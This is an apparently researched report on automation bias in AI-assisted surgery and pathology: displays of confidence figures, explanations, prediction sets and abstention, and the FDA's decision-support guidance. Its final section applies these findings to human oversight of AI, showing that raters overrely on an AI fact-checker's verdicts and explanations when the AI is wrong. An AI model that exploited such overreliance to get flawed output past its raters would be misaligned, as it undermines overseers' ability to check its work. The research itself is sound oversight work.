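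When the AI's confidence was below 90 percent, clinicians agreed with it slightly less (by 0.19 points on a five-point scale) than when they saw only a label, and they took about 50 percent longer to decide. When its confidence was 90 percent or more, their accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower. Rezaeian and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to overreliance on an AI that was right about 80 percent of the time.

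The evidence for caution after low figures is better than the evidence for overreliance after high ones, though neither is strong. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. Images that leave an AI unsure are probably also harder for people, which could explain the extra time. Accuracy fell by 8.7 points after low figures and by 1.5 points after high ones, but only the smaller fall was statistically significant, which is difficult to reconcile.

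A confidence figure helps only if it is calibrated. Suppose a display shows a 95 percent chance of cancer for a group of margins, but only 80 percent of them contain cancer. If the surgeon then observes something five times as common in healthy tissue as in cancerous tissue, the chance of cancer falls to 44 percent, but a surgeon who believes the display would put it at 79 percent. The inflated figure could lead to a needless cut even if the surgeon reasoned perfectly.

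Confidence figures can also fail when people most need them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players worked with AI teammates. Each team gave its own answer, then saw two AI answers with confidence figures and explanations before settling on a final one. When the players and the AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to pick the correct answer worked little better than chance. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI wrongly answered carbon with 93 percent confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87 percent.

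Even a well-calibrated figure may not lead to the best decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), gave volunteers two-choice questions, such as which period a painting came from. The volunteers marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw advice on the same scale and could then change their answer. They were told the advice came from an AI, but it was the average answer of earlier participants. The advice was right about 80 percent of the time and roughly calibrated.

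People changed their answers only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to model how people respond to advice, then searched for the displayed confidence that would make final answers most accurate. The resulting function stretched the log odds and added a constant, without changing which answer the advice favoured. For example, adding a constant of 1 without stretching would turn 60 percent confidence into 80 percent. In a test with 100 British volunteers, final accuracy was 5.2 points higher when the displayed confidence was exaggerated than when it was unaltered.

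The likely reason is that people give good advice too little weight, as they did in the experiments with coloured dots, and exaggeration compensates for this. A binary output is an extreme form of this exaggeration, since it presents a score just above the threshold as firmly as a score near 1. It may help people who underrely on a model that is better than they are. But exaggeration also hides which cases are doubtful, and it would do harm where the person is more accurate than the model. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test the method on clinicians. They acknowledge that it misleads users and say it is not ready for practical use. Surgeons might also stop trusting a device if they found out that it exaggerated.

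A single percentage is quick enough to read during an operation, and the London team already showed one on request. For outlines on an image, the percentage can also vary across the image. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* tested an uncertainty display with nine physicians reviewing AI outlines on scans. Their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. The time saving is encouraging, but higher trust is an improvement only if the outlines are accurate enough to justify it.

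### Heat maps and written explanations

An explanation is supposed to let people check the AI's answer, but it can also make them more confident without making them more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that revealed an AI's output in stages to separate the two effects. Twenty-seven volunteers solved visual puzzles by inferring the missing panel of a pattern. They answered first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing either a written explanation or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

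| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The answer alone improved accuracy but not confidence. Adding an explanation raised confidence without improving accuracy any further. As with the polyp software in colonoscopy, the danger is that people who feel more confident will skip a further check.

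Cohen and colleagues then gave different displays to separate groups of 20. On visual puzzles, none of the richer displays improved accuracy significantly over showing the answer alone. People who read written explanations corrected 16 percent of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw probabilities corrected 38 percent, but this difference could be due to chance. The two groups also saw output from different AI models, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot.

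Logic questions from a law school entrance test gave the opposite result. The AI was right on six of the ten questions.

| Display with logic questions | Followed correct advice | Corrected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

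The AI's explanations helped people both accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, and only this group did better than the AI alone. This is probably because a reader can check each step of a logical argument against the question, but must first see a visual pattern to check a sentence about it. Consistent with this, explanations in the trivia tournament that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12 percent more often. But teams also trusted explanations for superficial features, such as quotations, that did not predict whether the AI was right.

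Surgical images resemble the visual puzzles more than the logic questions. A written explanation would also take time to read, so it is better suited to planning before an operation or reviewing it afterwards. A heat map is faster to read, and it exposes an error if the highlighted spot is plainly irrelevant, but not if the model used the right spot and still gave the wrong answer.

A heat map can also highlight an area that a doctor might wrongly dismiss as irrelevant. Tschandl and colleagues found that their network relied more on the surrounding skin when it predicted actinic keratosis, a precancerous growth, than for other diagnoses. Sun damage causes these growths and is visible in the skin around them. After 189 medical students learned to look for this damage, they recognised 47 percent of the growths, up from 33 percent. Surgeons might similarly get more from heat maps in training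 than during an operation, because in training they have time to work out why the model relied on a particular area.

### Prediction sets

A display can list every plausible label instead of showing only one. Conformal prediction chooses the list so that it contains the correct label at a rate fixed in advance, called the coverage. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common version, which has three steps, illustrated below with invented numbers.

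1. Take cases that the model did not train on and whose true labels are known. Suppose there are nine tumours, and the model gave their true types probabilities of 95, 90, 88, 80, 75, 70, 60, 35 and 10 percent.
2. Choose the coverage, here 80 percent, and multiply it by the number of cases plus one. This gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the eighth-highest probability, 35 percent, becomes the cut-off.
3. For each new tumour, list every type with a probability of at least 35 percent.

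If the model assigns probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 percent to three possible types for a new tumour, the display lists the first two types. If the probabilities are 92, 5 and 3 percent, it lists only the first.

The method works if the new tumour comes from the same population as the nine earlier ones. The model's probability for the tumour's true type is then equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. It has an 80 percent chance of ranking in the top eight, in which case the list includes the true type. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, which is an advantage over a confidence figure.

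However, the guarantee is an average over patients, and Hullman and colleagues warn that people sometimes mistake it for a statement about the patient in front of them. A system can meet the guarantee and still fail on a rare disease. If seven margins in 100 contain cancer, a system could reach 95 percent coverage by listing the correct label for all 93 healthy margins and only two of the seven cancerous ones.

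Designers can set a separate standard for dangerous errors, but they need many examples of such errors to show that a system meets it. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tried to certify that AI systems in three imaging tasks would make severe errors at no more than a chosen rate. It succeeded in two tasks at a limit of 5 percent but in none at 1 percent, because there were too few severe cases to support the stricter claim.

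Small samples also make the ordinary guarantee unreliable in practice. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, classified images of colon tissue with a coverage target of 90 percent. When they set the cut-off from only ten cases, 19 percent of attempts produced a system with coverage below 85 percent. With 200 cases, the problem disappeared. A hospital that sets the cut-off once, from a handful of its own operations, could end up with coverage below its target and not know it.

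In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues tested whether people can use such lists. They randomly assigned 450 volunteers to one of three tasks, such as naming an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second. Some had no help, some always saw three suggestions, and some saw a conformal set whose length varied with the model's uncertainty. Both kinds of list contained the correct answer about equally often. People were more accurate with the conformal sets in all three tasks, though not consistently faster.

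The conformal sets helped most when they contained a single label and so looked exactly like a verdict. No group saw only the model's best guess, so the trial does not show that sets are better than verdicts. In two of the three tasks, people who saw the sets were less accurate than the model's best guess alone.

Medical studies have mostly examined the lists themselves. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), which classified cancers, the list still contained the correct label in 79.7 percent of cases where the model's best guess was wrong. A doctor could then avoid the error, but would still have to choose the right label from the list. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found that the lists often included unlikely labels too. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) leaves tests of radiologists'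 accuracy and speed to future work.

A prediction set that lists a few tumour types would suit a surgical team that can ask a pathologist to decide between them. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* points out that a yes-or-no question has only four possible sets: yes, no, both or neither. The last two give the surgeon no answer, so a prediction set for a breast margin amounts to a verdict with the option to abstain.

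### Abstention

A system for breast margins could abstain on doubtful cases, as Sturgeon does with brain tumours. Suppose it classifies 90 of 100 margins correctly, and eight of its ten mistakes are among the 20 margins with the least decisive scores. If it abstains on those 20, it classifies 78 of the remaining 80 correctly, or 97.5 percent. The surgeon can then rely more on the verdicts and use the time saved to examine the other 20 margins.

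Cohen and colleagues calculated how a similar rule would have performed on their visual puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's answer if the AI's two highest probabilities were far apart and otherwise kept the volunteer's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5 percent, compared with 60.5 percent when the volunteers decided for themselves how to use the same probabilities. This suggests that the information was good enough but people used it badly. However, the researchers devised the rule after the experiment, and the volunteers solved only a quarter of the puzzles without AI, while surgeons should be much better than that at their own work.

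Abstention gives no help in the hardest cases, where the surgeon may need it most. It also removes only the errors made with low confidence, so the system can still be wrong with a high score, for instance on a type of tissue missing from the training data. In the example above, two of the 80 remaining verdicts are wrong, and a surgeon who has learned to expect 97.5 percent accuracy may be less likely to question them.

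A weak model would also have to abstain often. In the FDA's data on Claire, 817 of 1,830 margins fall in the middle band, where the score hardly changes the probability of cancer. A display that abstained in that band would give no verdict for 45 percent of all margins.

People can also decide when to mute an AI. In one part of the trivia tournament, AI teammates could answer without the team's approval, and teams could mute them after seeing how they performed. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting the AI than they would have by leaving it on, but 73 percent of the decisions to mute came later than they should have. Those players learned immediately whether each answer was right, so a surgeon who learns about a mistake days later would probably take much longer to switch off a poor system.

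During an operation, a surgeon can read an abstention quickly, since the display needs only a third word such as "uncertain". But the surgeon then has to assess the tissue unaided, take a sample or send it to a pathologist.

### Judging first and seeing the AI second

If people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, they at least have an independent opinion to compare with it. Paige Prostate's instructions require this order. But the protection seems weak, as the Milan mammography experiment suggested. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) also found that 108 volunteers, who answered questions about meals for people with diabetes, were about as willing to follow bad advice as good advice. When the AI's advice was wrong, they abandoned 94 of their 203 correct answers (46 percent). When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42 percent).

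Committing to an answer can also make people defend a mistake. In the staged puzzle experiment, each additional point of confidence in the first answer reduced the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42 percent. In the trivia tournament, teams whose wrong first answer matched one AI teammate's answer failed to adopt a correct AI suggestion 64.5 percent of the time. A surgeon who has announced that a margin is clear may similarly find it harder to accept a correct warning.

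Some designs also make people reflect on the advice. Chen and colleagues gave each group of 18 volunteers a different kind of support after the AI's answer. Showing the AI's confidence improved accuracy, but questions that prompted people to reconsider the advice did not. The researchers suspect the questions demanded too much effort.

*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* tested the effect of reflection on 20 Japanese physicians by requiring half of them to judge whether the AI could be trusted in each case. That half diagnosed 41.5 percent of the cases correctly, compared with 46 percent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking people whether to trust an AI is of little use if they have no good way to tell, and these physicians' judgements about the AI were right only 61.5 percent of the time. They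 made the correct diagnosis in 54.5 percent of cases when they judged the AI correctly and in 20.8 percent when they misjudged it.

A surgeon could follow the reading order in seconds by saying "I would take another slice here" before the result appears. The London display, which stayed off until someone pressed a pedal, also allowed the surgeon to look first. Writing an answer for every margin would take much longer, and one English hospital abandoned a similar procedure for prostate biopsies because it took too long. A series of questions during an operation would be even harder to justify, since there is no good evidence that such questions improve decisions.

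### Comparing the displays

The figures in this table come from different tasks and participants, so they show the kind of effect each display can have but can't be used to rank the displays.

| Display | Time needed | When the AI is wrong | When the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | One word to read | 28% of errors corrected in logic questions (Cohen and colleagues) | 63% of correct answers followed |
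| Several probabilities | 4.6 seconds (Tschandl and colleagues) | Accuracy fell by 6.3 points with altered output | Accuracy rose by 9.5 points with real output |
| Confidence figure | Half as long again if low (Rezaeian and colleagues) | A low figure prompts caution, but a high one may reassure falsely | A low figure may discourage a correct answer |
| Written explanation | A passage to read | 48% of errors corrected in logic questions, 16% in visual puzzles | 89% and 84% of correct answers followed |
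| Prediction set | No consistent change (Cresswell and colleagues) | The correct label may still be listed | Most helpful with one label |
| Abstention | A full assessment of each withheld case | Removes doubtful errors but not confident ones | Withholds some correct verdicts |
| Judging first | One extra answer per case | 46% of people's correct answers abandoned (Chen and colleagues) | 42% of people's wrong answers corrected |

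In the visual puzzles, people were not significantly more accurate with any richer display than with the AI's answer alone, and in the logic questions, probabilities were no better than a bare answer. Explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy, and clinicians reading breast ultrasound images reported more stress when the display showed a location as well as probabilities. A surgeon can also read a one-word answer without looking away from the instruments for long.

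The volunteers in the puzzle experiments were much less accurate than the AI, so they gained by following it and had little knowledge of their own to add. Surgeons usually do have such knowledge, but a plain verdict doesn't indicate when that knowledge should outweigh the AI's answer.

For a reasonably accurate model, the most promising compromise is probably to show a one-word verdict when the score is decisive and "uncertain" when it is not. The display would mark the location in either case, and show the score and other details only on a second screen or when the surgeon presses a pedal. Surgeons would then spend extra time mainly on the doubtful cases. They would still need to look at the tissue before the word appears, because this design would not catch mistakes where the score is decisive.

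## How FDA rules treat single-answer software

A company that wants to sell surgeons such a display in the United States has to deal with the FDA, which regulates much medical software as medical devices. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. One condition is that users can check the advice for themselves, so the FDA discusses automation bias when it explains which software qualifies.

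### The four criteria

Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria in the statute, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains one by one:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
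3. It supports health professionals by giving them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables them to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

An AI system that classifies images during an operation fails the first criterion. The FDA applies this criterion to any image acquired for a medical purpose, including video from a camera in the abdomen and Claire's near-infrared scans. It also treats genetic sequences as patterns, so Sturgeon's tumour typing fails too. The same reasoning applies to a warning that analyses a continuous pressure curve.

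A different display would not change this. In one of the FDA's examples, software that examines an abnormality in an image and gives the doctor a prioritised list of possible diagnoses is a device. Software that calls a skin lesion malignant or benign is also a device. The exemption therefore gives designers of surgical systems no reason to prefer a list, a score or an outline to a one-word answer.

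A company might try to avoid the image criterion by splitting its product into two programs. The FDA treats a radiologist's written report, or the number of marks made by a legally marketed detection program, as medical information, not an image. The second program could therefore take "three suspicious areas" from the first, add the patient's history and recommend whether to cut, without analysing any image.

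During an operation, that program would still fail the fourth criterion, because the FDA holds that people making a critical, time-sensitive decision are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The agency applies this reasoning to software that uses a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke to indicate whether to start a drug. It does not define "time-sensitive" in minutes, but it also keeps full oversight of software that predicts heart problems over the next 24 hours, which suggests that even a day can be too short.

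### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA publishes its interpretation of the criteria as guidance, which is not legally binding. It issued one version in September 2022, replaced it on 6 January 2026, and reissued the new version with a small correction on 29 January.

Both versions define automation bias as the "propensity of humans to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system" and distinguish commission errors from omission errors. The FDA draws different conclusions from the bias in each version.

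The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) discussed automation bias mainly under its third criterion, on recommendations. The FDA wrote that the bias may be more likely when software gives "a single, specific, selected output or solution" instead of a list of options or complete information. It reasoned that users tend to accept a single output without considering what else they know, and that urgency makes this worse. The FDA considered software that gave one specific answer, or that advised on an urgent decision, to be directing doctors and not just supporting them.

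The 2026 version omits the statement about single outputs. It discusses automation bias under the fourth criterion as a reason users need enough time and information to review the advice.

| Question | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does one specific answer fail the third criterion? | Yes | Yes, but the FDA will not enforce its rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
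| Does a risk score count as a specific answer? | Yes | The FDA dropped this statement and now tolerates some long-term risk scores |
| Which criteria does urgent use fail? | Third and fourth | Fourth |
| Does the FDA link single answers to automation bias? | Yes | No |

The reissue on 29 January deleted a reference to time-critical decisions that did not fit the new approach. In its examples of several urgent alerts, the FDA still writes that the software fails "Criterion 3 or 4" because it gives a specific output and supports an urgent decision, but does not say which reason applies to which criterion.

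The FDA gives no reason for dropping its statement about single answers. In 2022 it cited only one source for that statement, a paper from a 2004 aerospace conference, and later experiments with clinicians do not clearly confirm the statement. In the dermatology experiment, a list of seven probabilities misled people when the researchers put a wrong diagnosis at the top. Radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities became no more accurate on average. On this evidence, the FDA was right not to assume that a list protects users. But these experiments do not show that single answers are safe, and the FDA had claimed in 2022 only that the bias "may be more likely" with them.

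The FDA's old treatment of risk scores was also odd because it put them in the same category as labels, even though a probability usually contains more information. Neither could qualify for the exemption, but a list of treatment options could. A company hoping for exemption in 2022 therefore had no reason to replace a label with the score behind it.

### When one answer is enough

Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA may exercise "enforcement discretion" over software that gives a single recommendation. The software is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements for devices. The FDA illustrates the limits of this policy with pairs of similar products.

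| The FDA does not intend to enforce its rules | The FDA keeps full oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts them for the next 24 hours |
| Drafts a summary and a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image itself |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during the operation from near-real-time measurements, to prompt immediate action |
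| Assigns a patient with chronic back pain to one type of care | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |

The back-pain example is very close to a binary output. The software might choose between conservative treatment and referral to a spine surgeon, and the doctor sees only its choice. The FDA tolerates this because the input is the patient's history and documented findings, and a doctor in a clinic has time to review the recommendation.

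Deciding when only one option is appropriate is difficult. Suppose diagnostic software gives its leading diagnosis a probability of 97 percent for one patient and 60 percent for another. If it names only that diagnosis in both cases, the doctor cannot tell which patient may well have something else. The FDA's example of such software avoids this problem by naming one diagnosis only when the alternatives are "highly improbable" and several otherwise, much as a prediction set does. A company that follows the example closely would therefore have to build software that recognises doubtful cases, even though the guidance no longer contains a warning about single outputs.

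### Deregulation or clarification

The change can be called deregulation when compared with the earlier guidance. The law firm Akin Gump concluded in *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* that the 2022 version significantly narrowed the exemption proposed in a 2019 draft. The 2026 version gives back part of what companies lost. Some risk scores that the FDA classed as devices in 2022 can now reach doctors without its review. Congress did not change the criteria between 2022 and 2026, so the difference comes from how the FDA interprets them and how willing it is to enforce them.

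The FDA presents the document as clarifying the scope of its oversight. That description is partly accurate, since specific outputs still fail the third criterion and urgent software still fails the fourth. It is also more logical to discuss urgency only under the fourth criterion, because that criterion is about checking the advice, and time matters mainly for that.

The FDA's new guidance seems to deregulate software that works from patient records at an ordinary appointment, because companies can now sell products without the review that the FDA previously expected. Software that reads images during an operation counted as a device under the old guidance and still does. The only change for its designers is that the FDA no longer officially warns that showing a single answer may itself encourage overreliance.

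The 2026 version also adds a useful recommendation to put the information that matters most for the decision first and make further detail available as appropriate, so that users are not overloaded. The FDA wrote this for exempt software, but it also suits an operating room display that shows one word and gives the details at the press of a foot pedal.

### What the FDA asks of a device

How much evidence a company needs depends partly on the route to market. Galen Second Read received clearance, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Claire needed premarket approval, the most demanding route. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft the FDA published for comment in January 2025, gives the most detailed account of what the agency wants from AI products on any route.

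In the draft, the FDA separates the performance of the model alone from that of the "human-AI team". For software that helps doctors interpret images, it says the main evidence is typically a reader study, which compares doctors' accuracy with and without the device. Paige Prostate went through such a study. A reader study is a better test than standalone accuracy, but an average can hide overreliance. If correct advice helps many readers and wrong advice misleads a few, the average shows only the net gain.

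For a binary output, the FDA suggests calculating sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and likelihood ratios. For a continuous risk score, its suggestions include a calibration plot, which compares predicted with observed risks, and decision curve analysis, which weighs benefits against harms at different thresholds. A company that displays only a label, not the underlying score, may therefore not have to show that the score is calibrated. That is reasonable while the score stays hidden, but if the company later displays it, surgeons would need evidence that a predicted risk of 80 percent matches the observed risk.

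The FDA also wants to know how the company chose its thresholds. If users can change the setting, the labelling should give the accuracy at each setting, explain when each is appropriate and tell users how to see which one is active. It should also list known limitations, such as a rare form of disease that was scarce in the training data. This would give surgeons much of the information that a yes-or-no output leaves out, but they would read it in a manual before the operation rather than on the screen during it.

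The FDA also warns in the draft that when a system discards poor-quality images before classifying the rest, the discarded images may include the hardest cases. A system that discards more images can look more accurate than another with the same model. The FDA recommends reporting how many cases the system drops and recalculating its accuracy as if it had got all of them wrong. This advice also matters for displays that abstain.

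The same check would be useful for a system that withholds doubtful verdicts. In the earlier invented example, a system abstained on 20 of 100 margins and classified 78 of the other 80 correctly, an accuracy of 97.5 percent. Counting every abstention as a failure lowers this to 78 percent. This underestimates the system's ability, but it prevents a company from advertising 97.5 percent without mentioning the 20 margins that got no verdict.

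Human-factors testing examines how people use the product. If a device involves a "critical task", one that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all, the company has to test whether users make dangerous errors. In the draft, the FDA acknowledges that users of complex AI models may not be able to verify a recommendation easily. It also warns that explanations and visualisations can significantly mislead users, and asks companies to test them on the people who will use them. The visual puzzle experiment, in which explanations raised confidence but not accuracy, supports that request.

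The FDA has also set "special controls", which are requirements that all pathology software of Paige Prostate's type must meet. These include labelling that presents the software as an adjunct and tells pathologists to use it together with a complete standard evaluation of the slide. As with Claire, part of the protection against overreliance is an instruction to the user.

### What Claire's approval required

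The FDA approved Claire on 3 March 2026. The manufacturer had to supply laboratory tests, software and cybersecurity checks, a test of the algorithm alone, usability testing and the randomised trial. The FDA did not refer the application to its outside advisory panel, saying the panel had already reviewed much the same kind of information.

The trial measured the decisions surgeons made with the device, which is closer to real use than testing the algorithm alone. But it did not compare reading the scans with and without AI marks, and the FDA did not require it to. The manufacturer calculated the algorithm's accuracy on the trial's margins only afterwards.

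The public summary lists a test of the system's usability and of the training programme, names the standards the manufacturer followed and gives the result as "Passed". It does not describe the tasks or any errors users made.

The FDA called the risk that surgeons might let Claire override suspicious findings "theoretical", and relied on training and labelling to limit it. Surgeons in the trial had classroom training in reading the scans, then practised on tissue from five to ten patients with guidance from a company expert. The summary reports no test of whether this training keeps surgeons from trusting an unmarked scan too much.

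This is weak protection. In its 2025 draft, the FDA cautions that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. In studies of automation bias in other fields, training and instructions did not prevent the bias. The trial's rule that surgeons take every planned slice first was better protection, but it does not apply in ordinary use.

The evidence also gives little guidance on which patients need more caution. The manufacturer had not recorded breast density, so it used age as a substitute, since younger women tend to have denser breasts. Surgeons using Claire identified 2 of 10 positive margins in women up to 50, 3 of 21 in women aged 51 to 64, and 11 of 34 in older women. The FDA saw no clinically meaningful difference between the groups, but with so few positive margins, the study could easily have missed one. Surgeons therefore have little basis for deciding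 how far to trust the device when operating on dense breasts.

### Changes after approval

The FDA approved a plan that lets Claire's manufacturer retrain the algorithm on new clinical data and move to a more efficient design without a new application. The new version must be no worse than the old one on sensitivity, specificity and a general measure of accuracy, and its pattern of detections must remain stable. The manufacturer must notify users of changes.

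The requirement for a stable pattern of mistakes is sensible, because a surgeon who has learned which marks to ignore could be misled if the model began to make different ones. But the tests for a retrained model cover only the model. To find out whether surgeons would notice the change, the manufacturer would have to test surgeons who are used to the old version.

The FDA's approval order (2026) does not name any follow-up study. It requires annual reports that include the number of devices sold, so the FDA can judge how common adverse events are. The reports about TruDi are hard to interpret partly because nobody has published how often surgeons used it. Sales figures will help with Claire, but they don't measure how often each device is used. One device may scan tissue from ten patients a year or from several hundred.

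The manufacturer must also report within 30 days if it learns that the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. This rule works best when the failure is visible. If a surgeon cancels a planned slice because Claire has marked nothing, and cancer remains, the software may have worked exactly as designed. The pathology report will show a positive margin, but that is common after breast-conserving surgery, so perhaps nobody will connect it with the device. In the trial, 28 patients still had a positive margin after the surgeon had used Claire, and the investigators attributed no adverse events to it. That was fair, because the surgeons had missed those margins before using the device, but it shows how easily false reassurance could go unrecorded in ordinary use.

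Recalls are a poor measure of overreliance for a similar reason. The Reuters investigation of TruDi cited a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43 percent of which came less than a year after the FDA authorised the device. The early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed some faults. But companies usually recall a product because they have found something wrong with it, so the count does not measure how often doctors followed a wrong answer from software that had no defect to correct.

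### Testing users with wrong answers

No FDA rule appears to require companies to show users deliberately wrong AI output and measure how often they follow it. But manufacturers must already identify hazards "in both normal and fault conditions", including those that result from user error. A company could reasonably treat a surgeon accepting a wrong verdict as such a hazard and test for it, and FDA reviewers could ask it to.

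But a company could satisfy much of the usability advice without doing so. In the 2025 draft, the FDA asks whether users correctly receive, understand, interpret and apply the information. A surgeon who reads "not suspicious", understands it and leaves the tissue alone has arguably done all of this, even if the output is wrong.

Ordinary reader studies include some wrong output, but an accurate system makes too few mistakes to study. In the Paige Prostate study, the software would have wrongly cleared about five of the 171 cancers. With 16 pathologists, that gives about 80 readings of the same five slides. If two of those cancers were obvious, the result would reveal little about how pathologists respond to misses in general. More accurate software would leave even fewer mistakes to study, and people are also likely to trust it more.

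A dedicated test would be fairly simple for a device like Claire. Surgeons could examine stored scans of tissue that pathologists have already assessed, first with some correct marks removed and some false ones added, then with no marks. This would put no patient at risk, and the radiology experiments with planted errors used much the same method.

The results would need careful interpretation. Surgeons who meet many planted errors may become suspicious, and surgeons at a desk have more time than they would during an operation. The FDA would also need a standard for deciding what counts as a pass, since even a good system will sometimes mislead people. One option is to combine the test with the software's standalone accuracy. Let G be the gain in a surgeon's accuracy when the AI is right, L the loss when it is wrong, and a the share of cases in which it is right. The AI improves average accuracy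 if

a × G > (1 − a) × L

If right answers add 5 percentage points and wrong answers subtract 30, the software has to be right in more than 30/35, or about 86 percent, of cases. An ordinary reader study would show whether the software meets this standard in the cases tested. The separate figures for G and L would also show what happens if its accuracy falls at another hospital or after an update. (The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, so for surgery the FDA would have to weight missed cancers and needless slices differently.)

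Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness alone may not prevent it.

The FDA will soon have an opportunity to be more specific, when it completes its draft guidance on AI devices. In fiscal 2026 the draft was a lower priority, which the FDA planned to complete only if resources allowed, according to MedTech Dive. So was a document on what human-factors information companies should submit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA's plans for fiscal 2027, published on 1 October 2026, now list the AI device guidance among its top priorities, together with guidance on surgical robots and a first draft on generative AI. In the final version, the FDA could ask companies to report separately how users perform when the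 AI is right and when it is wrong. Companies that already run reader studies would mostly need to analyse data they have, adding planted errors if the software makes too few of its own.

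## What this implies for supervising AI systems

AI companies train and test their systems partly on people's judgements of the output, and more and more of that output is too hard or too long for people to check properly. Suppose a chatbot answers "Why are some lakes green?" with a page of text, and a rater who is not a biologist has only a few minutes to decide whether one sentence about phosphorus and nitrogen is true. A second AI system could help by searching the web and giving its own opinion. Researchers use the terms scalable oversight and amplified oversight for methods like this, which let people supervise AI systems on work they could not check unaided.

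The rater and the surgeon both receive a judgement from a system that may well be more accurate than they are, and neither has time to redo its work. In both cases, the designer must choose whether to show a verdict, a score, the reasons or the evidence. Fact-checking is far easier to study than surgery because researchers can hire hundreds of people to do it online, and most participants in the experiments below were online recruits rather than surgeons.

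### Ten ways to help a fact-checker

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used 1,918 sentences from real answers by Google's chatbot Gemini. Trained raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The study's AI fact-checker splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web and picks out word-for-word quotes. It then explains what the quotes imply for each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that gave that verdict as its confidence, and this share was fairly well calibrated.

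Ten groups of about 72 people then rated sentences. One group had no help, and eight saw different parts of the AI's output. The tenth saw two complete write-ups, one for the sentence being accurate and one against. The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The AI was right about only 60.5 percent of these, so always following it would have been a poor strategy.

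| What raters saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (calculated from the other figures) |
| Two opposing write-ups | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

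Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts gained about 15 percentage points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. They still overrelied on the AI when its confidence was added, and also when they saw only its verdict and confidence. Only the display with search results and quotes but no conclusions helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that a quote can be useful even if the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

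Showing a verdict alone, the condition closest to the yes-or-no output a surgeon sees, did not cause significant overreliance. This doesn't show that bare verdicts are safe, because the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. But it is further evidence that missing detail isn't the main cause of overreliance, since the clearest harm came when the verdict appeared with a confidence figure or an explanation.

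Raters saw a warning that the AI's information could be misleading, but some still relied on it too much. Jain and colleagues also tested a bonus for accurate work, equal to the hourly rate, and it did not reduce overreliance. These results are discouraging for safeguards that consist mostly of instructions, such as the warning in Claire's labelling that surgeons should never use it to rule out disease.

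Every form of help also made raters slower. A surgeon could not read search results during an operation, so the surgical equivalent of a quote would have to be something quick to inspect, such as the part of the scan that triggered the mark.

### Letting the AI's confidence decide who judges

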